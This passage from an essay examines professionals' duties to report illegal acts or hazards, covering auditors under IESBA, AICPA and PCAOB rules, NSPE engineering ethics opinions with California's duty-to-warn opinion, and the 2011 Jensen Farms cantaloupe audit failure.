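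The weakness of the IESBA code is that it cannot change national law. Where a statute or contract forbids disclosure, an auditor who discloses may be sued, and the code offers no protection. IESBA therefore lists legal protection among the factors to weigh before disclosing. American accountants have even less discretion. Under the AICPA's own NOCLAR rules, which took effect in 2023, an auditor may not go to an authority without the client's consent unless the law requires it.

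IESBA's 2012 draft would have required auditors to report some suspected illegal acts to an authority. After heavy criticism, IESBA settled for permitting them to report. The critics had a fair point about countries where auditors have no legal protection and the authority may be corrupt. But a permission puts auditors in an awkward position with a paying client, because they can't say the law left them no choice, and the client will know they chose to report.

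### The PCAOB's 2023 proposal

These rules mostly concern what auditors do after they learn of law-breaking. In the United States, a separate dispute over how hard they must look for it has gone unresolved since June 2023.

Section 10A requires procedures to detect only those illegal acts that have a "direct and material effect" on amounts in the accounts. Tax law is the usual example, since it determines how much tax a company owes. Breaking bribery, money laundering or pollution laws has an indirect effect, because it changes the accounts only through fines, lawsuits or lost business. The PCAOB's current standard, AS 2405, makes the same distinction. The accounting profession wrote the standard in 1977 and last revised it in 1988, and the PCAOB took it over in 2003. Under AS 2405, an audit does not normally include procedures designed to detect illegal acts with indirect effects. The auditor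 of the paint company, for example, found the dumping only because an invoice was missing.

The PCAOB proposed to drop the division. Auditors would have had to identify the laws and regulations whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts, assess the risk that the company had broken them, and look for signs that it had, including in sources outside the company. They would then have evaluated what they found and told management and the audit committee. At the paint company, the auditor would have identified environmental law at the start, because a large clean-up bill is an obvious possibility, and looked for complaints and letters from inspectors. The proposal covered detection and warnings inside the company, and did not change Section 10A's conditions for going to the SEC.

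A PCAOB board member argued for it in *A Return to Roots*, a speech given on the day of the vote. Investors treat a clean audit opinion as a green light, the board member said, but it comes with a "hidden caveat" that the accounts may be wrong because of illegal acts the auditor had no responsibility to find. The speech cited PCAOB staff research showing that breaches of supposedly indirect laws had led to substantial fines.

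The speech's main example was Wells Fargo, whose employees opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. The bank's auditor told senators that this conduct would probably have an insignificant effect on the financial statements. The bank lost $7.8 billion in stock market value when the scandal came out, paid nearly $5 billion in sanctions, and later agreed to pay $1 billion to settle a shareholder suit.

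This is good evidence that an "indirect" breach can become very expensive, but weaker evidence for requiring auditors to search for such breaches. The auditor's remark to the senators was a judgement about misconduct that everyone already knew about, and Section 10A already required auditors who know of an illegal act to consider possible fines and damages. Better detection would not have corrected that judgement, although it might have exposed the fake accounts years earlier.

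### Cost, competence and too many warnings

The board voted three to two to release the proposal for public comment. The dissenters, Duane DesParte and Christina Ho, were the board's only certified public accountants. They objected that the proposal would expand the auditor's role too far, to include legal judgements that auditors are not trained to make, and that the board had not shown that the benefits justified the cost. Audit firms and many companies made similar arguments in their comment letters.

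Critics kept asking what problem the PCAOB was trying to solve, according to remarks quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year*. They pointed to a steady decline in restatements (corrections to published accounts) and warned that companies would end up paying for the extra audit work. That work would be expensive, because a multinational bank answers to thousands of rules in dozens of countries, and just deciding which ones matter would take a lot of time. But restatements are a poor measure of the problem, because they count accounts that somebody found to be wrong, and a company can bribe officials or dump solvent for years without restating anything.

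The speech offered technology as a partial answer. Audit firms already advertise software that examines every transaction in a ledger for anomalies, so searching should be cheaper than it was in 1988. The software helps find fake invoices and odd payments, but it is much less useful for detecting pollution of the river, because solvent that a foreman pours away at night leaves no entry in the ledger.

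Critics also question auditors' competence, since accountants are not lawyers. Whether a payment to a foreign official's cousin is a bribe, for example, may depend on facts and case law that specialists dispute. Audit firms could hire lawyers, but that would add to the cost, and companies may be reluctant to show them much because giving legal advice to an auditor can forfeit its confidentiality in court. Supporters can reply that since 1996 Section 10A has required auditors to decide whether an illegal act is "likely" to have occurred, and nobody has shown that they are incapable of it. Supporters also stressed that under the proposal auditors would only have had to give reasonable assurance that the accounts were free of material misstatement, not carry out a compliance audit.

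Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different tasks. An accountant without legal training can suspect a crime on hearing that solvent is going into a river. But listing in advance every law that would be expensive for a chemicals company to break probably takes a lawyer. The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to search for violations than against a duty to flag what the auditor has already come across.

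Critics also feared that auditors would protect themselves by reporting every suspicion. Suppose an auditor finds 200 odd payments and thinks each has a 5% chance of being a bribe. Missing a bribe could end the auditor's career and a warning takes only an email, so the auditor sends 200 warnings, of which about ten are right. The audit committee, made up of part-time directors, has to find those ten and may stop reading after about 30 warnings.

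The outcome depends heavily on how much the auditor must check before reporting a suspicion. Section 10A requires the firm to determine whether an illegal act is likely, and a 5% suspicion falls short of that. Some initial work would remove most of the 200 before they reached the committee, but it would also remove some of the ten, cause delay and raise fees. No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed violations, but a committee can cope with a moderate number of false alarms if the auditor says how strong the evidence is.

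### Shelved and revived

After receiving comment letters and holding a public roundtable, the PCAOB stopped work on the proposal in late 2024 and issued staff guidance on the existing requirements instead. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB sets aside noncompliance with laws and regulations for now* reported that some investors thought greater openness about audit firms was more important anyway. In May 2026 the board's new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects left from the Biden years, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

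Within weeks, on 23 June, the board asked the public whether to take up NOCLAR again, as Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026). In August the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' own trade body, recommended making it a priority, along with fraud, auditor independence and a company's ability to stay in business, in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026). This seems surprising because the firms had fought the 2023 version, but they may simply prefer to help shape a narrower rule while the board is receptive.

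By November 2026 the PCAOB's official agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, included the project. Staff were still evaluating feedback and developing a plan, and the board had set no date for a proposal. The aim is now a "scalable, risk-based approach", aligned with Section 10A and, as appropriate, with the international standard ISA 250 and its American counterpart for audits of private companies. ISA 250 keeps a version of the old division. Auditors must obtain solid evidence about laws with a direct effect on the accounts, but for other important laws they mainly question management and read correspondence with regulators. If the PCAOB follows ISA 250 closely, it will drop the central change proposed in 2023. Auditors of American listed companies still work under the standard last revised in 1988.

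### How to read the filing numbers

In three months of 2025, IRBA received nearly four times as many first reports as the SEC had received in more than seven years, even though South Africa has a far smaller economy. This difference does not by itself show that American auditors keep quiet or that South African auditors report everything.

The two counts measure different things, because South African auditors report as soon as they have reason to believe that an irregularity occurred, while American auditors report to the SEC only if the company has failed to deal with something material. The South African duty also extends well beyond listed companies. IRBA's list of industries for these reports includes beauty salons, political parties and homeowners' associations. The comparison is fairer if it includes only the 75 irregularities that continued after the client had a chance to deal with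 them, but the gap is still large. The threat of prison presumably explains some of the gap.

The AICPA told GAO that the American figure was low because managers and boards usually take timely and appropriate action once they hear of an illegal act. If so, the low count is a sign of success, because the threat of a report to the SEC leads companies to act before one is needed. The AICPA had an interest in this explanation and had not specifically studied the question. The South African figures give it only limited support. Of the 102 irregularities that auditors confirmed, 27, about one in four, had ended by the second report. But thirty days is not long to sort out years of unpaid tax, and a small firm behind on its pension contributions may behave differently from a listed company facing the SEC.

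There is firmer evidence of some under-reporting. By May 2003 the SEC had received 29 reports from auditors and had accused auditors of failing to report in seven cases, or about one alleged failure for every four reports. The true ratio could be much worse, because the SEC can only pursue the failures it discovers. The SEC was also handling about 600 enforcement cases a year, of which about 23%, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing, while auditors were sending in only a handful of reports a year. But many of those cases may have involved misconduct that the auditor never noticed and so could not have reported.

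Only six of the 108 South African second reports concluded that no irregularity had existed. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the auditors were judging their own warnings and may have been reluctant to tell a regulator that they had wrongly accused a client. The figure also doesn't show how many of the genuine breaches were worth a regulator's time, because a late tax return and a looted pension fund each count as one report.

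A better measure would use the audit files. Inspectors from the PCAOB and IRBA already read samples of them, and could record every sign of law-breaking that an auditor noted, whether it proved well founded, and whom the auditor told. The share of well-founded concerns that never reached the right person would measure under-reporting, and the share of reports that were wrong or trivial would measure over-reporting. This method would still not count concerns that auditors deliberately left out of the files.

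## Engineers hired to inspect one thing who see another danger

The American and South African reporting duties for financial auditors apply only when somebody has broken a law. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a private membership body, American engineers have a wider ethical duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", whether or not the danger is illegal or falls within the work they were hired to do.

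The code gives little detail on what to do about a danger outside the job, so NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has decided such cases one at a time. According to NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide* (2021), NSPE's president appoints the Board's seven licensed members to interpret the code. The Board publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases, usually about an unnamed "Engineer A". In one case it condemned an engineer for not reporting bad wiring to the authorities, and in another it let an engineer leave a suspected bridge defect out of the report.

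### Case 89-7: the apartment building

In NSPE's *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989), a client who was selling an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to inspect its structure. The terms kept the report confidential, and the client made clear that he would repair nothing before the sale. The engineer found the structure sound. During the work, the client confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes. The engineer was not a specialist in either field, but he realised the faults could injure the occupants and told the client so. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his report and told no third party.

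Existing codes covered these faults, so the danger was uncovered only because it lay outside the assignment. The Board asked whether it was ethical not to report the violations to the public authorities. These were the main provisions it considered:

- Section I.1: engineers hold public safety, health and welfare paramount.
- Section II.1.a: if someone overrules an engineer's professional judgement and this endangers the public, the engineer must tell the client or employer, and any other authority that ought to know.
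- Section II.1.c: engineers do not reveal information they obtained professionally without consent, except as the law or the code authorises or requires.
- Section II.4: engineers act as faithful agents or trustees of their clients.
- Section III.4: engineers do not disclose confidential information about a client's business without consent.

Section III.4 has no exception, and on its own it would have required the engineer to stay quiet. The Board read it together with II.1.c, which allows any disclosure that the code itself requires. It found such a requirement in II.1.a, where it took "paramount" to mean that safety comes before confidentiality. It also drew on an earlier case in which an engineer continued with a project he believed was dangerous without a full-time site representative, after the client refused to pay for one. The Board wrote that both engineers "went along", and it concluded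 that the silence was unethical. The opinion lists all seven members and records no dissent.

The reasoning has a weak step, because nobody had really overruled the engineer's professional judgement. The client had raised the faults himself and wasn't going to fix them. But the conclusion is easy to defend without that step, because people were living with the faults, the one person who could order repairs had refused, and the authorities had no other obvious way of finding out.

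### Case 97-13: the bridge wall

NSPE's *Duty To Report Unrelated Information Observed During Rendering Of Services* concerns a bridge that a public agency was about to overhaul. The agency hired a firm of architects and engineers, which hired a civil engineer solely to identify damage to the pavement. Three months before the overhaul was due to begin, a police officer had lost control of his patrol car on the bridge. The car broke through the wall and fell into the river, killing him.

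Near the site of the crash, the engineer noticed what looked like an older defect in the wall and guessed that it had contributed to the failure. He wrote this in his notes and orally told the firm, which orally told the agency. The agency, through the firm, asked him to leave it out of his final report because it was outside his assignment. He agreed and told no other authority, but he kept his notes.

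The Board considered whether the engineer could ethically omit the information from the report, and whether he could refrain from telling another authority. Besides the confidentiality rule in II.1.c, it cited II.3.a, which requires reports to be truthful and include all relevant information, and III.1.a, which forbids engineers to distort facts. It also listed III.2.b, on refusing to sign plans that do not conform to engineering standards.

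It answered yes to both questions, but the second yes depended on the agency taking corrective action "within a relatively short period of time". The engineer had to follow up, and consider alternatives if the agency did nothing. He could not alter his field notes under any circumstances. The published opinion records no dissent.

### Certainty, competence and who already knew

Disclosure looks more justified at the bridge than at the apartment building in some ways, because someone had already died and the engineer had not signed a confidentiality agreement. The Board noticed both differences and still gave the more cautious answer. It said the case depended on certainty, because the owner of the apartments had essentially admitted serious violations, while the bridge engineer was guessing from a look at a wall.

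The Board also pointed out that nothing showed the bridge engineer to be an expert in structures. But competence alone can't explain the different outcomes, because the apartment engineer had no expertise in wiring either. He didn't need it, since the owner had told him about the violations. An engineer's expertise matters mainly when the engineer is the only source for the claim of danger.

Who already knew about the danger probably matters more than the Board's emphasis suggests. The firm and the agency both knew about the wall, the agency could repair it, and an overhaul was already planned. The Board thought the firm, which knew more about the project and the bridge's history, was far better placed to judge the defect. In such a case, a report to another authority adds little unless the agency fails to act. In the apartment building case, by contrast, the person who knew had already refused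 to act.

The Board's treatment of certainty is less convincing. It thought that speculating in the final report about whether the defect contributed to the officer's death would be irresponsible and might "unnecessarily inflame the situation". The link to the death was speculative, but drivers needed to know whether the wall was sound, and a structural specialist could have examined it without settling what caused the crash. The engineer could have written that he had seen an apparent defect at a particular spot, that he was not a structural specialist, and that one should look at it. The agency's request was mild compared with the client pressure on engineers at the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, but it left the warning in a subcontractor's notes and in some people's memories of a conversation.

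### The duty to warn in California

Four years before the apartment-building opinion, California state senator Leroy Greene asked the state's attorney general a similar question about a hypothetical engineer who inspects a building. The engineer determines that structural defects, in violation of building standards, create an imminent risk of serious injury. The owner does not plan to repair the building or tell anyone, and wants the findings kept secret. Van de Kamp and Da Vigo (1985), in *Opinion No. 85-208*, concluded that the engineer must warn the occupants or, if that is not feasible, notify building officials or another appropriate authority.

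They found no statute that required engineers to disclose the danger, and doubted that silence would breach the engineers' licensing law, so they based the duty on negligence. In general, a person who did not create a danger has no legal duty to rescue others from it, but they relied on an exception that came from a murder case.

According to Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, then released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

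Tobriner (1976), in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, wrote for the majority of the California Supreme Court that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn. A duty to protect someone from a third person can arise from a special relationship with either of them. Because the therapists were treating their patient Poddar, they had to take reasonable care to protect his foreseeable victim. The police also knew of the threat, but that knowledge alone did not give them a duty to warn Tatiana, because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar.

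The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that the lives warnings may save justify some unnecessary ones. A warning also affects a patient far less than locking him up does. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He rejected liability for therapists who merely should have predicted violence, and doubted that therapists should have to do more than tell the police. Two other justices dissented.

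Van de Kamp and Da Vigo reasoned that an engineer who has found an imminent danger is in the same position as a therapist who knows of a threat. They also had to address a 1980 ruling, *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. A juvenile offender had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without naming one. The county released him, and he killed a child within 24 hours. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because nobody could have identified the victim beforehand, but it left room for a duty towards a "readily identifiable" group. Van de Kamp and Da Vigo concluded that the occupants of an apartment building are such a group.

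The analogy is plausible on that point, since tenants have known addresses and a note under each door would reach them. It is weaker on the special relationship. A therapist treats the dangerous person, while an engineer has a contract with someone who owns a dangerous thing, and the opinion offers little argument for treating the two relationships alike. Van de Kamp and Da Vigo also wrote that the *Tarasoff* court had held a psychotherapist liable, but the court had only allowed the parents to amend their complaint and continue the case.

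Their conclusion covers an engineer who has determined, in the investigation the owner ordered, that people face imminent injury. The apartment engineer in the NSPE case learned about faults in someone else's field and had not determined that they were about to hurt anyone, so the conclusion does not clearly cover that case.

### What force these opinions have

The Board cannot take away an engineer's licence, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* carries a notice that its opinions "do not constitute legal advice". A lawyer might still cite a Board opinion as evidence of what a careful engineer would do. An attorney general's opinion is formal legal advice to the official who asked for it. California courts give such opinions weight but need not follow them. An engineer who ignored Opinion No. 85-208 would risk a negligence suit if somebody got hurt, and a judge would decide whether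 the duty existed.

California has had a binding rule on confidentiality since July 2003, and engineers can be disciplined for breaking it. Under the *Code of Professional Conduct* in the California Code of Regulations, engineers may disclose a client's confidential information when they discover a hazard to the public "within the licensee's field of professional expertise", or when the disclosure concerns illegal conduct. The apartment engineer probably could not use the hazard exception, because wiring was not his field, but the owner's code violations might well count as illegal conduct. A danger that is both lawful and outside the engineer's field fits neither exception. Because the rule only permits disclosure, an engineer who stays silent does not break it.

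### Later opinions

NSPE's Board has since ruled on several similar cases. *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (1990) and *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2018) supported disclosure most strongly. In three other opinions, on a wetland, sprinkler pipes and a storage building, the Board said the engineer should first raise the problem with the client.

| What the engineer learned | Whom the Board said to tell |
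|---|---|
| An expert working for a landlord's lawyer finds structural defects that immediately threaten the tenants | The tenants and the public authorities, although the lawyer wants secrecy |
| An engineer assessing fire damage calculates that a beam is far too weak, and other houses nearby have the same design | The client, building officials, homeowners and their association |
| An engineer drives past a client's site and sees illegal fill on a wetland | The client first, then the authorities if the client does not fix it |
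| An engineer designing a retaining wall sees sprinkler pipes in an unheated garage, where they may freeze | The homeowner, in writing |
| A client mentions a storage building put up without permits | The client, whom the engineer should urge to comply |

The beam case most clearly confirms that a danger outside the assignment can require an engineer to go beyond the client. The engineer had long experience in design and forensic work, and had measured the loads and done the calculations. He reported the defect to the insurance company that had hired him and called the state licensing board, which told him he had done enough. NSPE's Board disagreed because licensing boards enforce a legal minimum and NSPE's code sets a higher standard. It said he should contact the homeowners even though the threat was not imminent.

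Imminence therefore seems to affect how fast and how widely an engineer must act more than whether to act. The same opinion describes a county engineer who had closed a bridge with rotten piles. After a retired inspector who was not an engineer looked at the bridge, the county reopened it with a five-ton limit, and log trucks were soon crossing it. The Board expected the engineer to mount a "full-bore" campaign among county, state and federal officials. When a former owner feared that alterations to a barn might make it collapse under heavy snow, the Board asked only for written warnings to the new owner and the town supervisor, and for contact with a higher authority if the town did nothing. That preference for writing is also hard to reconcile with the bridge-wall case, where the Board had accepted oral warnings.

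In 1989, NSPE's Board said that the engineer's conduct in the apartment case could not be condoned. It softened that view in the wetland opinion, writing that an engineer told in confidence about systems outside his expertise could reasonably be "deliberate and cautious" before acting. The two statements are compatible if caution means checking the facts and pressing the owner first, but an engineer who wanted to stay silent could use the later one as an excuse.

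### Owners who would rather not know

Clients may confide less in engineers who report what they are told. One engineer told new clients at the first meeting that he would have to report any danger to the public, so they should use discretion in what they told him. The Board found this ethical. It was not convinced that clients would take the warning as a "wink" to hide violations, and it noted that what clients tell an engineer, unlike what they tell a lawyer, is not legally privileged. The NSPE opinion is right that fair warning is honest, but the seller of the apartment building would probably have taken such a warning as advice to keep quiet about the wiring.

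If reporting makes owners less open with engineers, the harm depends on how many owners would have made repairs after a private conversation. Suppose 100 owners know that their wiring is dangerous. If engineers keep secrets, 60 owners mention it and 15 of those agree to fix it. If engineers report, only 20 mention it, but inspectors make all 20 fix it, so reporting makes five more buildings safe. If only ten owners still mention it, reporting makes five fewer buildings safe than secrecy would. These numbers are invented, and with real ones either policy could make more buildings safe.

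Owners can also stop ordering inspections, though much less easily when inspections are compulsory. After a condominium tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, Miami-Dade County considered changes to its programme for recertifying old buildings. Slides from CALBO (2022), the association of California building officials, list the proposals, including a first recertification at 30 years instead of 40, a duty for design professionals to report, and notice to occupants. An owner who must commission an inspection has less to gain from choosing an engineer who keeps secrets, provided that every engineer has the same duty to report.

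### Speaking outside one's field

Engineers who comment on things they don't understand can cause needless alarm and damage reputations, as the Board feared in the bridge case. Under NSPE's code, engineers may express technical opinions publicly only if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. But an engineer can pass on an observation without offering a diagnosis. In the sprinkler case, NSPE required the engineer to warn the homeowner about freezing pipes but not to investigate or recommend a remedy, even though he had fire-protection credentials.

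Reporting a suspected danger works well when the recipient can check the warning. A bridge agency can send a structural engineer to look at a wall. A tenant who hears that the wiring may be dangerous can do little except worry, move out or call an inspector, so an engineer who is unsure usually does better to call the inspector directly. An engineer who thinks the ceiling may come down that night needs to tell the tenants first and say how sure he or she is.

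## The food-safety audit before the 2011 cantaloupe deaths

In July 2011, a food-safety auditor in Granada, Colorado, inspected the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a family business that grew cantaloupes. He wrote on the front page of his report that the farm put no disinfectant in its wash water. Although this was dangerous, he gave the shed a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. The farm began packing the season's crop within days.

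Some of the melons carried *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can kill older people and newborn babies. The outbreak made 147 people ill in 28 states; 33 of them died, and one woman miscarried. These are the final figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, given in *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012).

### How the farm came to stop using chlorine

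Most large retailers required growers to have outside audits. Jensen Farms chose PrimusLabs from one retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditing firms. PrimusLabs, a Californian company that did about 15,000 audits a year, subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety.

Staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce later interviewed the farmers, their distributor, the two auditing firms and the regulator. The committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) traces the problem to an audit in August 2010, the year before the deaths, when Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the shed a score of 95%. At the time, the farm cooled its melons in a hydrocooler, a machine that chills produce with water, and added chlorine to that water.

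One of the Jensen brothers told Walzel they wanted to improve their processes. According to the brothers, Walzel said the hydrocooler's recirculating water was a potential "hotspot" and that they should consider other equipment. Walzel later told the committee's staff he could not remember whether he had given any advice. The brothers also consulted a local equipment broker, then bought and converted a line that had previously washed potatoes. It sprayed the melons with untreated water.

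If the brothers are right, Walzel's concern was reasonable, because recirculating water can carry bacteria from one melon to the next. But the farm responded by removing the hydrocooler, and so lost the chlorine and presumably the chilling too. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official told the committee's staff that an auditor who gives such advice has an inherent conflict of interest. The advice was also incomplete, since nobody with the right expertise checked the hydrocooler's replacement.

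### How the shed scored 96%

PrimusLabs' auditors answered a list of questions, each worth a fixed number of points. The company's *Facility Audit Guidelines* (2005), which predate the version in force in 2011, describe the scoring. On a 15-point question, full compliance earned 15 points, a minor deficiency 10, a major deficiency 5 and non-compliance nothing. A total of 95% or more was "superior", and anything below 80% was "unsatisfactory". A facility could also fail for a single "egregious" non-compliance, whatever its total.

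James DiIorio, Bio Food Safety's auditor, spent about four hours at the shed on 25 July. He recorded three major deficiencies: wood on the unloading and packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and open doors that could let in pests. The three minor deficiencies included misplaced stickers on pest-control devices. Most of the five cases of non-compliance concerned paperwork, such as missing staff background checks and no written procedure for calibrating thermometers.

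The farm lost no points for the wash water, although DiIorio wrote on the front page that "No anti-microbial solution is injected into the water of the wash station". Food Safety News' *The Primus Audit Failures and Victims’ Allegations* (2014), a document from the victims' lawyers, gives the likely reason. The relevant question was about testing the disinfectant's strength, and its grades applied only to farms that used one. DiIorio noted that the farm washed with water only, marked the question "N/A" and recorded that the score was not affected. On this account, a farm could lose points for careless testing only if it used chlorine.

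A better audit question about disinfectant might not have changed the result. If a farm has already lost 40 points on a 1,000-point checklist, losing another 15 for missing disinfectant lowers its score from 96% to 94.5%, which still passes easily. Points for tidy paperwork make up for a hazard that can kill people, so hazards that serious need a rule that fails the farm automatically.

In *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*, Bill Marler quotes Trevor Suslow, a melon-safety expert who thought the auditor should have stopped the audit and told the farm to halt its operation. Marler represented most of the victims, so his account is partisan, but PrimusLabs could already fail a facility for one egregious fault.

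### What the checklist omitted and what the auditor missed

The FDA inspected the shed on 10 September, when people were already ill. The FDA's *Information on the Recalled Jensen Farms Whole Cantaloupes* reports that 13 of 39 swabs tested positive for listeria, 12 of them from the processing line. A larger team returned on 22 and 23 September. The FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) reports that team's findings that every field sample was negative and that the melons probably became contaminated in the shed.

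| Condition | Audit in July | FDA in September |
|---|---|---|
| Wash water | No disinfectant; no points lost | No disinfectant |
| Floor | 10 points out of 10 | Water pooled under the line, and staff could not properly clean the drain |
| Washing and drying equipment | "Total compliance" on ease of cleaning | Dirt still visible after staff had dismantled and cleaned it |
| Cooling before storage | No points lost | None, so moisture could condense on warm melons |

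DiIorio saw the problem with the wash water but had no way to score it on the checklist. The checklist probably did not cover cooling either, since the victims' lawyers complained about cooling without citing any question about it.

DiIorio has a weaker excuse for the floor and the equipment. The checklist covered whether the floor was easy to clean and free of standing water, and whether the equipment's design allowed effective cleaning, according to a newspaper comparison reprinted in Marler's *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*. He may have seen a drier and cleaner shed than the FDA did, because the farm knew the date of the audit weeks ahead. The victims also alleged that no melons were going through the line that day, in which case PrimusLabs' rules required him to end the audit. But the drain would have been just as inaccessible with the line idle.

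It is less clear how much the missing disinfectant contributed to the deaths. FDA officials told the committee's staff that the lack of disinfectant and the equipment were probable causes. But the FDA's published assessment does not list the missing disinfectant among the most likely factors, and a sample of municipal tap water from the line's spray arm tested negative. Disinfectant could still have helped stop bacteria from spreading between melons and machinery.

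### "Guidelines are opinions"

The FDA had published draft guidance on melon safety in July 2009. Its officials said that washing without a disinfectant was inconsistent with the agency's guidance, and that following the guidance would probably have prevented the outbreak. But the FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, and the auditors' defence depended on the difference between guidance and regulation.

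Robert Stovicek, PrimusLabs' president, said the firm's job was to compare clients with baseline industry standards, not to push them towards best practice. He said PrimusLabs would "be a rogue element" if it held farms to a higher standard, and that it lacked the expertise to choose which practices to promote. Walzel said auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations. "Guidelines are opinions," he told the committee's staff, and "regulations are law".

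The defence has some merit. A farmer who pays for an audit against agreed criteria can fairly object if the auditor adds new ones during the audit. Even Marler's own law firm, Marler Clark, hosts an analysis on its website arguing that the standard did not prohibit a single wash in untreated drinking water.

But Walzel's rule doesn't fit the score sheet. DiIorio took off points for misplaced stickers and missing background checks, which FDA regulations probably didn't cover for a melon shed. The defence also explains only the score, not why DiIorio could not have told the Jensens that the FDA advised against their way of washing melons. The Jensens had asked for advice a year earlier.

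In a letter to the FDA's commissioner, Democrats on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2012) argued that private auditors were often the only people who inspected a farm, so an audit that ignored the FDA's guidance left nobody to apply it. The certificate showed the 96% score but none of the deficiencies. Executives at Frontera Produce, the farm's distributor, said they "primarily look at the score" and did not ask growers to fix faults after a pass unless a buyer requested it. Frontera was the main commercial reader of the audit report, which contained DiIorio's sentence about the water.

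Regulators were unlikely to learn what the audit found. PrimusLabs had performed tens of thousands of audits since the mid-1990s and had never reported a finding to a federal, state or local authority, even when an auditor found something bad enough to end the audit immediately.

The letter overstates its case in places. It accuses the auditors of specifically recommending the dangerous equipment, but according to the staff report, the brothers said Walzel told them to consider alternatives. It also suggests that farms' freedom to choose their auditor may explain why more than 97% of PrimusLabs' audits ended in a pass. Advance notice could also explain much of the high pass rate, since only 153 of the firm's audits in 2010 were unscheduled.

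A buyer learns very little from a certificate that nearly everyone gets. According to the letter, another auditing firm, AIB, rated a peanut plant "superior" six months before the plant's products killed nine people, and gave an award to an egg producer two months before a salmonella outbreak.

### Did the auditor owe consumers a duty?

Marler counted 66 victims' claims in more than a dozen states. PrimusLabs repeatedly asked courts to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it owed no duty to people it had no contract with. In Indiana it relied on Cardozo's opinion in *Ultramares*.

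In reply, the victims cited section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. It applies to anyone who performs a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. If the provider is careless and those people are physically harmed, they can sue when the carelessness increased the risk, when the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed them, or when the harm occurred because someone relied on the work.

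| Court | Ruling on the claim against PrimusLabs |
|---|---|
| Federal, Wyoming | October 2013: no duty to consumers |
| Federal, eastern Oklahoma | December 2013: no duty. March 2014: the same judge let the claim proceed |
| Federal, western Oklahoma | January 2014: claim may proceed |
| Federal, Nebraska | February 2014: claim may proceed |
| Federal, northern Indiana | September 2014: claim may proceed |
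| State, Colorado | October 2014: dozens of claims may proceed |

The judge in *Underwood v. Frontera Produce LTD, et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, gave the fullest reasons for rejecting a duty. He found the audit too remote from an illness more than a month later. He also found that PrimusLabs did not control where the melons went, and that the victim had not alleged enough to show that a failed audit would have stopped their distribution. The court changed its decision after the victim pointed out that Frontera had admitted it would not have distributed the melons if it had known the audit results in advance.

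In *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014), Judge Lozano of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana answered the *Ultramares* argument by noting that Indiana no longer always requires a contract between the parties, and that a firm can take on a duty to consumers by agreeing to check that food is safe for them. He gave the Wyoming ruling little weight because it had not discussed section 324A. Earlier in 2014, Marler had counted nine courts that sided with the victims and three that sided with PrimusLabs.

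These rulings all decided only whether a claim could go ahead, so the judges had to assume that the victims' allegations were true. One allegation was that PrimusLabs had agreed to check the farm against FDA guidance as well as industry standards. If it had, the agreed criteria covered the wash water. According to The Produce News' *Dismissal denied in Listeria-related Primus suits*, the Colorado judge left the facts about the audit's "extent and purpose" for later. The courts therefore never decided whether an auditor is liable to consumers for a danger outside the criteria.

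The Produce News' *Claims settled in 2011 Listeria outbreak* reported in February 2015 that PrimusLabs, Frontera and the supermarket chain Kroger had settled the vast majority of the claims. A Denver judge approved settlements the following month, and their details are confidential (Insurance Journal, 2015). The victims are unlikely to have recovered much from PrimusLabs, the auditor, because an administrator had valued 61 of the claims at $45.6 million and the company had a $5 million insurance policy, about half of which had been spent on legal costs by 2014. The two Jensen brothers pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received five years' probation.

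### New rules for farms and for auditors of imports

PrimusLabs revised its audit manual in November 2011, after the first lawsuits. Marler quotes a passage that told auditors to follow crop-specific guidelines and best practice from reputable sources wherever these were stricter than the checklist. That instruction would have covered the wash water. It also suggests that an auditing firm can use outside guidance without overstepping its role.

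Retailers began testing melons for bacteria, and PrimusLabs expected buyers to require auditors to take swabs. Growers wrote their own safety guidelines, and a new edition is now available as Western Growers' *National Food Safety Guidelines for Cantaloupe and Netted Melons* (2026). Audits still use percentage scores. For example, Primus Auditing Operations (2025) gave a garlic producer a preliminary score of 99% and a final score of 100%.

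The FDA also turned some of its advice into law. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2013) expected a proposed rule on fresh produce to address the kinds of problems with wash water and equipment found at Jensen Farms. The final rule, issued in November 2015, requires equipment that workers can clean adequately and wash water with no detectable *E. coli*. It does not require a disinfectant in every wash, so a single rinse in clean tap water could still comply.

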